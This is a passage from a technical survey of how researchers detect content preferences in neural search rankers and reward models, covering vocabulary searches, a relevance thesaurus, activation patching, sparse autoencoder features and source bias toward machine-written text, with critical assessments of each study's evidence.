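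Both rankers started from the same pre-trained BERT, so the shared topics could come from pre-training and the differences from the two datasets. Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the data by reading the 200 ClueWeb09 queries. They counted 8 about nature, 14 related to ethnicity and roughly 24 about diseases, and noted that some queries about cities or hotels had brought in documents related to nature and religion. They attribute the frequent topic words to these queries and documents.

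The counts don't support this explanation very well. Diseases were three times as common as nature among the queries, yet nature was one of the two most prominent topics among the ClueWeb09 words. The words on each topic also need to be counted separately for queries on that topic and for other queries. If the search chose disease words mainly for the 24 disease queries, the ranker was matching the topic of the query, as it should. A preference for disease words would be spurious only if the search also chose them for the other 176 queries.

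Wang and colleagues also checked whether the recurring words were common in the collection or had high mutual information with the relevance labels. Mutual information measures how much the presence of a word reveals about whether a document is relevant. The words were not common and did not have high mutual information, and Wang and colleagues left the cause for future work.

This rules out less than it seems to, because a rare word has low mutual information with relevance even if it only occurs in relevant documents. Suppose half of the training passages are relevant, and a word occurs in one passage in 10,000, always a relevant one. The word then carries about 0.0001 bits of information about relevance, out of a possible 1 bit, but a network could still learn that it is an excellent sign of relevance. A better check would be to calculate what share of the passages containing "tornadoes"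 were relevant.

Chance in training could also be the cause, since copies of one BERT ranker sometimes had opposite preferences in the ABNIRML tests. Running the vocabulary search on several copies would show whether they all favour "tornadoes".

### Searches on newer models

The study used a version of BERT from 2018, so its word lists may not hold for current rankers. Most later work that draws on the study is about attacks. The survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024) classes the study's method as a word-substitution attack. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a gradient-guided search to LLM rerankers, but uses it to write natural-sounding text that promotes a chosen item. *One Word is Enough* (2026) inserts a single word from the query. No one seems to have repeated the topic analysis on a current LLM reranker.

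The closest thing to a replication is a study of text embedding models, which include dense retrievers. In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the vocabularies of 40 such models for what they call sticky tokens. Inserting a sticky token into a text several times moves the text's similarity to any other text towards a fixed value, usually the average similarity between the model's own token embeddings. For the base version of Sentence-T5, "lucrarea" (Romanian for "the work") moves similarities towards about 0.8.

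The search first gives each token a rough score by inserting it eight times into one sentence in each of a few sampled pairs. It then tests the top-scoring 2% on a much larger set of pairs. All of these pairs start less similar than average, so the search looks for tokens that make unrelated texts seem related. It found 868 such tokens across the 40 models.

A sticky token could raise a document's score for nearly every unrelated query only if the query vectors lie close together. Chen and colleagues report that the vectors of all 40 models concentrate in certain directions. But the token lowers some similarities as well as raising others, so it can also lower the document's rank for the queries it answers.

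In retrieval tests, sticky tokens lowered some models' scores far more than others'. On a collection of scientific claims, they reduced Sentence-T5's score from 45.8 to 26.8, while ordinary tokens reduced it only to 44.6. The score of E5-base, a newer model, fell from 71.9 to 71.0 with sticky tokens and to 71.4 with ordinary ones.

The tokens mostly suggest faults in how the models split up text, rather than favoured topics. About 7% are control tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a text, and about 22% contain characters from outside the English alphabet, often as fragments of words. Others are ordinary words, such as "carpet" for E5-base. The test measures the effect of eight repetitions on arbitrary sentence pairs, so this result does not show that E5-base favours pages about carpets.

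### A thesaurus of query words and document words

Many content preferences depend on the query. A ranker may reward "Ford" only when the query contains "car", and a search for words that help under all queries would miss this. Kim, Rahimi and Allan therefore searched for pairs of words. *Discovering Biases in Information Retrieval Models Using Relevance Thesaurus as Global Explanation* describes the relevance thesaurus they built for a small cross-encoder. Each entry has a query word, a document word and a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the document word matches the query word.

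To fill in the thesaurus, Kim and colleagues trained a second network, PaRM (for partial relevance model), to score fragments. The cross-encoder can't do this itself from one-word queries and documents. For the query "Who is Plato", it would probably give the one-word document "Plato" a low score, because the document contains no information about him.

In the first phase, PaRM learns to split the cross-encoder's score into two parts. A program cuts a span q₁ out of the query and leaves the rest as q₂. It then makes two copies of the document, d₁ and d₂, and in each one hides words to which the cross-encoder pays little attention in connection with that part of the query. The two partial scores have to add up to a total:

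$$S(q,d) = \mathrm{PaRM}(q_1,d_1) + \mathrm{PaRM}(q_2,d_2)$$

Training adjusts PaRM until the difference in S between a relevant and an irrelevant passage matches the difference between the cross-encoder's scores for the same two passages. The number of hidden words varies at random, so PaRM sometimes receives only one word of the document and also learns to score single words.

These scores have no fixed scale, so one can't tell which are large enough to count as a match. The second phase fixes this by using PaRM inside BM25. When a query word is missing from a passage, BM25 uses the passage word with the highest PaRM score instead and counts it as a fraction of an occurrence. For example, if the query word is "car" and the best match in the passage is "vehicle", with a score of 0.68, BM25 treats "car" as occurring 0.68 times. Training then adjusts PaRM so that these fractions rank relevant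 passages above irrelevant ones.

With the constants that Kim and colleagues used and a passage of average length, the query word "car" contributes the following to the score:

| The passage contains | Counted as | Multiplier on the rarity weight of "car" |
|---|---|---|
| "car", once | 1 | 1.00 |
| "vehicle" but not "car" | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| "Ford" but not "car" | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| "Honda" but not "car" | 0.28 | 0.45 |

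After training, PaRM scored 10,000 frequent query words against 100,000 frequent document words, a billion pairs in all, which took about 700 hours of GPU time. Kim and colleagues kept the 553,864 pairs that scored above 0.1.

### How well the thesaurus describes the ranker

On 1,000 MS MARCO queries, adding the thesaurus to BM25 raised the average correlation with the cross-encoder's scores from 0.484 to 0.580. This means the surrogate accounts for roughly a third of the variance in the scores for a query, up from a quarter. It also ordered 67% of document pairs as the cross-encoder did, up from 63%.

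The thesaurus leaves most of the cross-encoder's advantage over BM25 unexplained. On the 2019 Deep Learning queries, it raised BM25's NDCG@10 from 0.516 to 0.550, while the cross-encoder reached 0.763. This is expected because a thesaurus gives each pair of words the same score in every context, while a cross-encoder can use word order and phrases.

Kim and colleagues compared PaRM with a thesaurus made from local explanations. They used the method of Llordes and colleagues to pick out important document words for 400,000 queries, matched each word to a query word, and added up the matches. The resulting thesaurus barely improved BM25, which reached an NDCG@10 of 0.518. Local explanations may not add up to a global one, but the comparison put them at a disadvantage because the matching step gave the cross-encoder single words as queries and documents, a use that Kim and colleagues consider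 unreliable.

A more serious concern is that the thesaurus may describe the cross-encoder's training data rather than the cross-encoder itself. Only the first phase uses the cross-encoder's scores. The second uses MS MARCO's relevance labels, so PaRM could learn a word association that helps on MS MARCO even if the cross-encoder ignores it.

The results for other rankers fit this concern. With the thesaurus, BM25 correlated as well with SPLADE (0.583) as with the cross-encoder that the thesaurus was meant to explain. The gain was smallest for Contriever, the only ranker in the comparison not trained on MS MARCO, and more than twice as large for a version of Contriever that was. Kim and colleagues conclude that the thesaurus can explain models with similar training data. That makes it more widely useful, but it also means an entry is only a hypothesis about any particular ranker until someone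 tests it by running that ranker on edited documents.

### Car brands, years and a stray letter

Kim and colleagues found three oddities in the thesaurus and tested each one on five rankers by editing documents. The two columns of numbers in the table are correlations between the thesaurus scores and the ranker's scores for the edited documents. TAS-B is a dense retriever.

| Ranker | Trained on MS MARCO? | Car brands | Years | Tolerates a stray "a"? |
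|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | yes | 0.28 | 0.75 | yes |
| SPLADE | yes | 0.41 | 0.22 | yes |
| TAS-B | yes | 0.37 | 0.48 | no |
| Contriever | no | 0.42 | 0.42 | no |
| Contriever, trained further | yes | 0.20 | 0.67 | yes |

The thesaurus links "car" more strongly to some brands than to others. Kim and colleagues found 382 pairs of a query containing "car" and a relevant document that mentioned one brand but nothing else specific to that brand. They replaced the brand in each document with each of 29 brands in turn and averaged the scores for each brand. Volkswagen had the highest average (0.43) and Mazda the lowest (0.09).

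The replacement design is sound, but the correlations are weak evidence for the thesaurus's ranking of brands. With 29 brands, a correlation must exceed about 0.37 to be significant at the 5% level, and the cross-encoder's is 0.28. The original Contriever, which learned nothing from MS MARCO or the cross-encoder, has the highest correlation, and training it on MS MARCO lowered that correlation. If these brand preferences are real, they may come from pre-training rather than from the ranking data.

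A low correlation doesn't show that a ranker treats brands equally, either. The ranker could strongly favour Mazda over Volkswagen in a way that the thesaurus fails to predict. Comparing the gap in average score between the highest- and lowest-scoring brands with the usual gaps between neighbouring documents would measure the bias more directly.

The second oddity is that the thesaurus gives most years a high score as a match for the query word "when", but years around 2015 score much lower. Microsoft put together the MS MARCO data around that time. Kim and colleagues suggest that people asking "when" usually want something more specific than the current year. A ranker that learned this in 2015 would continue to give 2015 a low score in later years.

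The cross-encoder's correlation of 0.75 and Contriever's rise from 0.42 to 0.67 after training on MS MARCO both fit the explanation, but the test used a single query, "when did North Carolina join IFTA", and a single one-line document in which only the year changed. Other questions could give quite different results, so the experiment needs repeating with a few hundred of them.

The third oddity has the best evidence. The thesaurus contains many pairs in which the document word is the query word, or a close match for it, with a stray "a" or "â" at the end. These stray letters come from an encoding error in MS MARCO that turned closing quotation marks and apostrophes into "â". BERT's tokenizer then removes the accent. A ranker trained on such text can learn to ignore a final "a", and might match "cud", the food a cow chews again, with CUDA, a computing platform.

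Kim and colleagues took 500 relevant documents that shared a word with the query and attached each letter of the alphabet to that word in turn. With the cross-encoder, "a" raised the score slightly, while every other letter lowered it a lot. Those 25 letters control for the effect of adding any letter, and few experiments in this field have controls as good. Contriever developed the preference for "a" only when it was trained on MS MARCO. TAS-B was trained on the same data and didn't develop it, so the error in the data can lead to the preference but doesn't always do so.

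Kim and colleagues point out that such a bias isn't always a fault, since some words are more likely to occur in relevant documents. They also expect the biases to matter less in real searches than in their tests, because real documents differ in many other ways that affect the score more. All their findings concern BERT-based rankers trained on MS MARCO, and they didn't test whether the biases came from that training or from BERT.

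The thesaurus's scores can't go below zero, so it can't represent a word like "acceptable" that lowers a document's score. A word that helped under every query would also be hard to spot, because it would appear as thousands of separate entries.

### Scoring every one-word answer

An exact search is possible when the whole text is one token long. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran such a search on ten reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. A reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs one score for how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. The model has the same form as a cross-encoder, with the prompt in place of the query and the response in place of the document.

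Christian and colleagues gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the response, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. A single word is a natural response to this prompt, so the method avoids the trouble cross-encoders have with one-word documents. The search covers every token, so it needs no gradient estimates or list of candidates and can't miss a favoured token.

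Models with similar purposes ranked the vocabulary quite differently. Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and words such as "wonder", "hope" and the obscure "sonder", while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model mostly to fragments of computer code.

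Both models also placed some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", near the very bottom. To check whether this was only because the name of a group is an odd answer to the question, Christian and colleagues compared the models with a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. "Black people" came about 200th of roughly 7,500 items in the human ranking and about 6,600th on average in the models' rankings. The website's users don't represent the general population, but the question is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The researchers suggest that the models learned to penalize the words themselves because they occur disproportionately in the unsafe responses that annotators rejected.

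Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. This could be because positive words are common in English, so Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word is. With this control, the number of models showing a significant effect, out of ten, fell from eight to five for "the greatest thing ever" and from ten to two for "the best thing ever", but rose from seven to eight for "the worst thing ever". Word positivity explains a good part of the effect for the positive prompts but none of it for the negative one.

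The search covers only single-token responses because the number of possible responses grows too fast with length. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token responses, and scoring them all at a thousand per second would take about two years. For longer responses, Christian and colleagues used a method that proposes new tokens from gradients, as the search by Wang and colleagues does.

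Longer responses can score much higher than any single token suggests. The Gemma model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.6, but it gave 9.4 to a three-token response consisting of "LIFE", a full stop and the asterisks that mark bold text. Many of the highest-scoring long responses were ungrammatical. A complete ranking of single tokens therefore doesn't reliably predict how longer responses will score, and a complete search for single words to add to a document would have the same limitation.

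### Changing one cause at a time

Two later studies show how one could separate the effects of pre-training from those of the training data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, repeated the exhaustive search with 54 prompts and sorted the words using a list from psychology. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower.

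They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training, narrowed for about the first third, and then held steady. In further runs with different amounts of data, the gap became small only with roughly 100,000 or more human preferences. Since the two reward models differed only in their starting models, the remaining gap must come from that difference.

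*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) instead kept the starting model fixed and changed the training data. Retrievers trained on passages with the relevant text near the start gave the highest similarity scores to documents with the same layout, and those trained on passages where the relevant text came late favoured documents where it also came late. This held for two quite different starting models, so the training data largely determined the position preference.

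These results don't show whether the preference for "tornadoes" came from the pre-trained model or the ranking data, because one kind of preference depended on the starting model and the other on the data. Finding out would require both fine-tuning several pre-trained models on the same ranking data and fine-tuning BERT on MS MARCO without the passages about natural disasters.

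## Looking inside the model: probes, activation patching and sparse features

Retraining a ranker can show where a preference came from, but not how the finished model computes it. To learn how, researchers study the model's activations, the numbers its layers produce between the text and the score. They can locate the components that carry a property and test whether the score depends on them, but they usually have to start from a property they already suspect the model uses. They also learn little about how much a preference matters in real searches, because one component can cause the whole effect of an added word even when that effect is too small to change a document's rank.

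The rankers in this section are transformers, which hold one vector per token in every layer. Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's, and feed-forward blocks then process each vector separately. BERT-style models put a special token, CLS, at the start of the text, and many compute the score from its final-layer vector.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. To build one for the word "household", a researcher could run a few thousand passages through the ranker, half of them containing the word, and record the activation vector h from one layer. A logistic regression then learns a weight vector w and predicts from the dot product w · h whether the passage contains the word. If the probe also classifies new passages correctly, the layer contains information about the word. *Which Neurons Matter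 in IR?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2024) mentions probes for abilities such as recognising names and judging whether two texts have similar meanings.

Information that a probe can read may not affect the ranker's scores. Suppose a dense retriever's vectors have only two numbers. The first measures how much a document is about stain removal, and the second is 1 if the document contains "household" and 0 otherwise. A probe can read the second number perfectly. But if the second number in every query vector is 0, the word has no effect on the score. For the query (2, 0), for example, the documents (3, 1) and (3, 0) both score 6.

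*Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (Van Marken and Petcu, 2025) describes probing as a way to find correlations rather than causes. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the model may store the property in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

If a retriever scores with a dot product and the probe reads the final document vector, a quick check is to take the dot product of the probe's direction w with many query vectors. Where the result is near zero, moving a document along w barely changes its score for that query. Activations in earlier layers still have to pass through the rest of the network, so the researcher has to change them and measure the score again.

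### Activation patching

Activation patching makes such a change by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff adapted it to retrieval in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*. They studied TAS-B, a dense retriever with six layers of twelve attention heads each, and asked where it computes the effect of an additional query word (the TFC1 axiom). Van Marken and Petcu repeated the experiment. It takes three runs per document:

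1. Baseline run: the model reads the document with a filler word, "a", added at the end. This gives the score s_base.
2. Perturbed run: the model reads the document with a query word in place of the filler. This gives s_pert, and the program saves all the activations.
3. Patched run: the model reads the baseline document again, but the program replaces one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved one. This gives s_patch.

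The patching score is the share of the query word's effect that the copied activation brings back:

$$\text{patching score} = \frac{s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{pert}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

If the three scores are 70, 72 and 71.5, the patching score is 0.75. A patching score of 0 means the copied activation had no effect, and a negative one means it moved the ranker's score in the wrong direction.

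In the reproduction, the information about the added word ended up in the CLS token in the last two layers, as it had to, because TAS-B computes its score from that token. The reproduction also identified three attention heads in the first three layers, which van Marken and Petcu number 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 (layer, then head, counting from zero). The first two mostly draw on other occurrences of the same word in the document, and the third draws on the CLS token. TAS-B reads the document without the query, so these heads presumably respond to any repeated word, and the repetition raises the document's score only if the query contains that word.

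The same heads mattered little for documents in the bottom tenth of the ranking. Copying their outputs lowered the score when the query word came at the start of the document instead of the end. These heads therefore do not reward query words in general.

The original study had found a fourth head, 3.8. Van Marken and Petcu traced the discrepancies to the original code, which put the filler word in a different place than the paper described. Correcting this removed the fourth head and shifted much of the credit from existing occurrences of the word to the added one. Patching results are evidently very sensitive to small differences between the two documents.

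Both studies also used a highly selected set of queries. For each of about 6,800 MS MARCO queries, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff chose the query word that changed the scores most, then kept the 100 queries with the largest average change. This is technically reasonable because the patching score divides by that change and becomes unstable when it is small. But the results describe how TAS-B processes an added word in the 1.5% of queries where it has the strongest effect. Other heads might be responsible in other queries, and the size of the effect in this sample can't be used to estimate its size in ordinary queries. A random sample of queries, with raw changes in score instead of ratios, would address both problems.

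### Diminishing returns

Van Marken and Petcu extended the experiment to the TFC2 axiom, under which each further occurrence of a query word should add less to a document's score. Using the same 100 queries, they compared documents that had K added copies of the word plus a filler with documents that had K + 1 added copies, for K from 1 to 10.

Adding one more copy lowered the score in about 8% of document pairs at K = 1 and in about 39% at K = 10. BM25 never lowers the score for an extra copy when the documents are equally long. The patching analysis excludes these pairs, so it covers only cases where the extra copy raised the score.

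Heads 0.9 and 1.6 again had mostly positive effects, and two new heads, 1.0 and 1.9, had strong negative ones. For top-ranked documents, these effects grew in size with K up to 5, and logarithmic curves fitted the growth closely (R² of 0.92 and 0.98). Van Marken and Petcu conclude that the heads behave in line with TFC2, because logarithmic growth slows as K increases.

This conclusion is doubtful for two reasons. Each curve has two free constants and is fitted to only a few points. Also, a patching score is a ratio, the head's effect divided by the total effect of adding one more copy. If each further copy adds less to the ranking score, the denominator shrinks as K grows. Suppose a head always adds 0.1 to the ranking score while the total effect of another copy falls from 1 to 0.5. The head's patching score then doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, even though its contribution hasn't changed with K.

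### Patching the role in a prompt

*How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used patching on LLM rerankers. Its prompts cast the model as a search assistant and varied three words, describing it, for example, as a "reliable" assistant that ranks passages "accurately" or a "clumsy" one that ranks them "wrongly". With negative roles, the NDCG@10 of Llama 3.1 8B on the 2019 Deep Learning queries ranged from 0.094 to 0.555, depending on the wording.

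To trace the effect, they copied activations from a run with a positive role into a run with a negative one and measured how far this restored the original gap between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Information about the role started in the role's own tokens in the early layers, interacted moderately with the instruction in the middle layers, and then moved to the final token, where the model produces its answer. Copying activations at the query or document tokens changed almost nothing. Two other models and a second dataset gave similar results.

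The role therefore seems to change how the model answers rather than how it represents the document. It could still affect content preferences, because the final token might draw different information from the same document under different roles. Measuring the effect of a word such as "household" under both roles would test this.

Individual heads had low patching scores, at most 0.124, yet disabling a single head could change the results considerably. This pattern would be expected if the heads work together. If an output needs signals from two heads, copying one signal into a run that has neither won't produce the output, but removing one from a run that has both will destroy it. Disabling a head can also do unrelated damage by putting the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

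### The gradient shortcut and its errors

Patching needs a separate run for every component and document. That is feasible for TAS-B's 72 heads but not for the roughly 200,000 neurons that Vast and colleagues studied in MonoBERT, a cross-encoder. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Here, M is the model's output, a is an activation in the run that receives the patch, and δ is the saved activation minus a.

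Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive the error of this estimate:

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

The matrix H describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Suppose M = a² and the patch raises a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, and adding it to the estimate gives the true effect of 8.

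Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score. A score of 1, as in the example, means the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can then correct only the components with high scores. Adding the second-order term takes about three times as much computation as a plain backward pass. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

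Most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Examining the component alone therefore can't show whether an estimate is reliable. Zhang and Wang tested general language models, so the size of these errors in rankers is an open question.

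The corrected estimate can still miss an effect where the output is flat, as it was for the document with both "carpet" and "rug". The gradient and its rate of change are both zero there, so the estimate is zero too. Taking small steps helps because the later steps leave the flat region.

### Which neurons matter

Vast and colleagues looked for the most important neurons in MonoBERT using integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from an input of padding tokens to the real query and passage. They averaged each neuron's attribution over many pairs from eight datasets, separately for pairs the model correctly judged relevant and pairs it correctly judged non-relevant. The most important neurons for the two judgements hardly overlapped.

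The researchers then set the selected neurons to zero and had MonoBERT rank each relevant passage among 20 others that BM25 had retrieved. The table shows how much NDCG@10 fell on MS MARCO. For the rows that cover several datasets, the researchers selected neurons for each dataset and zeroed only the neurons that appeared in every selection.

| Neurons set to zero | Top 0.1% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|
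| Important for "relevant" on MS MARCO | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| Important for "non-relevant" on MS MARCO | 42.9% | 52.1% |
| Important for "relevant" on every dataset | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| Important for "non-relevant" on every dataset with such labels | 2.4% | 12.2% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 0.1% | −0.1% |

The attributions clearly identified neurons that the ranking depends on, since removing random ones had almost no effect. Vast and colleagues also conclude that two sets of neurons handle relevance independently of the dataset, but the evidence for this is weaker. Removing the neurons shared by all datasets hurt the ranking much less, although some of that difference must come from removing fewer neurons.

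None of these neurons has a description, so the study can't show which words or topics MonoBERT favours. An investigator could add a word to many passages and check whether these neurons respond, but this only tests words the investigator already suspects.

### Splitting a vector into features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe. Sparse autoencoders try to solve this by rewriting an activation vector h as a few active features out of many. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025), the autoencoder has 32 times as many features as h has numbers. It computes

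$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so about k features per vector stay active. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h. The original vector is then approximately a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

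To label a feature, a program collects the passages that activate it most strongly and asks a language model what they have in common. In an example from Park and colleagues, the strongest feature of a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s was labeled "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960", and a weaker one was labeled "Economic inflation definition and causes".

In a retriever that scores with a dot product, the features also divide up the score:

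$$q\cdot\hat{h} = q\cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\,(q\cdot w_j)$$

Here, w_j is the direction of feature j. To search for universal preferences without guessing them beforehand, one could rank the features by how often q · w_j is positive over a large and varied set of queries. Each feature found this way would still need to be tested on edited documents, because its label might be wrong.

Park and colleagues trained autoencoders on vectors from SimLM, a dense retriever, for 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and half a million queries. Searching with the reconstructed vectors lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.411 to 0.371 with k = 128 and to 0.328, a drop of a fifth, with k = 32. The features therefore leave out part of the vector, and a preference could be in that part.

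The version with more active features (k = 128 rather than 32) was more accurate but harder to interpret. Park and colleagues showed a language model nine passages that strongly activate a feature and one random passage that doesn't. The language model identified the random passage in 86% of cases with k = 32 and in 76% with k = 128, compared with 10% by guessing.

They also tested whether the labels help people predict SimLM's behaviour. Annotators saw a query, two passages and the features of all three, and chose the passage that SimLM had ranked higher. They were right in 90% to 94% of cases. Since they could read the passages, simply picking the more relevant one would often have worked. The most informative condition paired a relevant passage that SimLM had missed with another passage that it had placed in its top thousand. Choosing by relevance should do badly there, yet the annotators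 were right 92% of the time. (Passages without a relevance mark may still be relevant, which makes the test somewhat easier than it sounds.)

These experiments describe features without changing them. Good labels may predict the ranking because they summarise the passages well, even if SimLM's score depends on something else that correlates with the labels.

### A vocabulary that the retriever's own score does not use

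*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies an autoencoder to each token's vector instead of to one vector for the whole text. The autoencoder learns 32,768 features from general web text, with 16 active per token. The method sums each feature's activations over the document, takes the square root of each sum, and uses the results in place of word counts in BM25.

This worked surprisingly well. The table shows average NDCG@10 over the 15 datasets of BEIR, a standard collection of search tasks.

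| Model | Its usual scoring | BM25 on its features |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic, a newer dense retriever | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT without retrieval training | – | 0.245 |

(BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419.) The gap was much larger on LIMIT, a test that is easy for word matching and very hard for retrievers that compress a text into one vector. Contriever alone found 2.7% of the relevant documents in its top twenty results, while BM25 on Contriever's features found 51%.

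Contriever's token vectors evidently contain distinctions that are lost when it scores documents in the usual way. This is the same situation as with the "household" probe, but on real data. A list of the features in a retriever's token vectors therefore shows what the retriever could use, and much of it would be wrong as a list of preferences.

A language model classed about a third of the features as lexical, such as one for the word "bridge", about a tenth as narrow concepts, such as buying, and most of the rest as broad topics, such as archaeology. Clavié and colleagues checked 500 of these judgements and agreed with all of them. Perfect agreement is unusual for such vague categories, and people who label the features before seeing the model's answer might agree with it less. The study didn't test whether changing a feature would change Contriever's own ranking.

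### Erasing features from a document's vector

*Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does change them. Its explanations are labelled features that are active for both the query and the document. Cai and colleagues suspected that an autoencoder misses meanings that a document only implies, so they trained small networks to predict, from a document's vector, the vectors of its summary, its purpose and a set of questions it answers. A feature counts as shared if it is active for the query and for the document's own vector or one of the predicted vectors.

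For a question about Marx's account of profit and a passage on employers and wages, an ordinary autoencoder found shared features such as "Detailed explanations of concepts", while Xetrieval found "Surplus value and capitalist profit". The second label is far more informative, but its feature was active only in a predicted view, not in the document's own vector, which the retriever scores.

The experimenters therefore tested the features on the original vector. For a set S of shared features, they removed the part of the document vector z that lies along the features' directions, then compared the result with the query again:

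$$z^{\setminus S} = z - \Pi_S(z - b)$$

Π_S is the projection onto those directions and b is the autoencoder's constant. On all seven datasets, erasing the features lowered the similarity, and on average it did so more than erasing the same number of features from an ordinary autoencoder. Keeping only the features raised the similarity. Features of the document that the query didn't share had the opposite effects.

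These results show that the selected directions carry much of the similarity, but not that their labels are right. Take a query vector (1, 0) and a document vector (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Erasing the document vector's first coordinate, the direction it shares with the query, leaves (0, 0.6) and lowers the similarity to 0, while erasing the second leaves (0.8, 0) and raises it to 1. Any method that finds shared directions will produce this pattern, however those directions are labelled. To test the label, one would remove the statements about surplus value from the passage and check whether both the feature's activation and the score fall.

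Cai and colleagues also strengthened or weakened sets of features for a whole task. They chose the features on 30% of the queries and measured the effect on the other 70%. Weakening the features made the rankings worse on most datasets, and strengthening them maintained or improved performance, except on a collection of tweets. These changes altered the ranking itself, though the experiment used reconstructed vectors rather than the retriever's own.

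### Steering the query

In *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) changed features inside two retrievers, SimLM and a small version of Qwen3-Embedding. They also compared the features of 2,000 queries before and after a language model added text to them, choosing queries whose results improved with the added text. The features that changed most consistently included one for questions about prices, amounts and other quantities.

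They then combined the selected features' directions into one vector, weighting each by its average change, and added it to every new query's representation. The query text and document vectors stayed the same. The table shows NDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100 for the Qwen retriever.

| Change to the query's representation | MS MARCO | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.35 | 58.44 | 62.83 |
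| Selected features | 36.37 | 59.06 | 63.26 |
| Random features | 36.31 | 58.33 | 62.53 |
| Selected features, weights shuffled | 36.21 | 57.87 | 62.20 |
| Selected features, direction reversed | 36.20 | 57.77 | 62.10 |

The controls are good. Reversing the vector made the results worse on every benchmark, as it should if the direction matters. But the gain on MS MARCO is only 0.03 points, and the larger gains come from the two small Deep Learning query sets, where differences of half a point can easily be due to chance. SimLM gained more, with 0.4 points on MS MARCO and about 1.5 and 1.4 on the two smaller sets.

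The features also account for little of the added text's effect. With the text itself, the Qwen retriever reached 64.8 and 66.8 on the Deep Learning queries, so steering reproduced only about a tenth of that improvement. Steering adds the same vector to every query, so it can't supply the specific words that an expansion contributes.

Dong and colleagues found that combining about 32 features worked best, so their result doesn't show what any single feature contributes. To test whether the feature for quantities makes the ranker prefer passages with prices and amounts, one could add only that feature and check whether those passages rank higher.

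## A disputed case: do neural retrievers prefer machine-written text?

Source bias is a tendency to rank machine-written text above human-written text of the same meaning. Several research groups have studied it with different kinds of evidence, and they disagree about its cause. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) first reported the bias in retrievers built on pre-trained language models. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that word-matching methods, such as BM25, vary in which source they favour.

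### How researchers pair and score the texts

Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing passages, using the prompt "Please rewrite the following text". They mixed the rewrites with the originals, so each passage competes with a version of the same meaning when a retriever searches the collection. *Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark of this kind, with 16 datasets. The pairs aren't strictly controlled, because rewriting changes many properties at once, including length.

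To score the preference, researchers compute NDCG twice for the same ranked list. One calculation counts only human-written passages as relevant and the other counts only machine-written ones. The relative difference is

$$\text{Relative } \Delta = \frac{\mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{human}} - \mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{machine}}}{\tfrac12(\mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{human}} + \mathrm{NDCG}_{\text{machine}})} \times 100$$

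It runs from −200 to 200, and a negative value means that machine-written text ranked higher.

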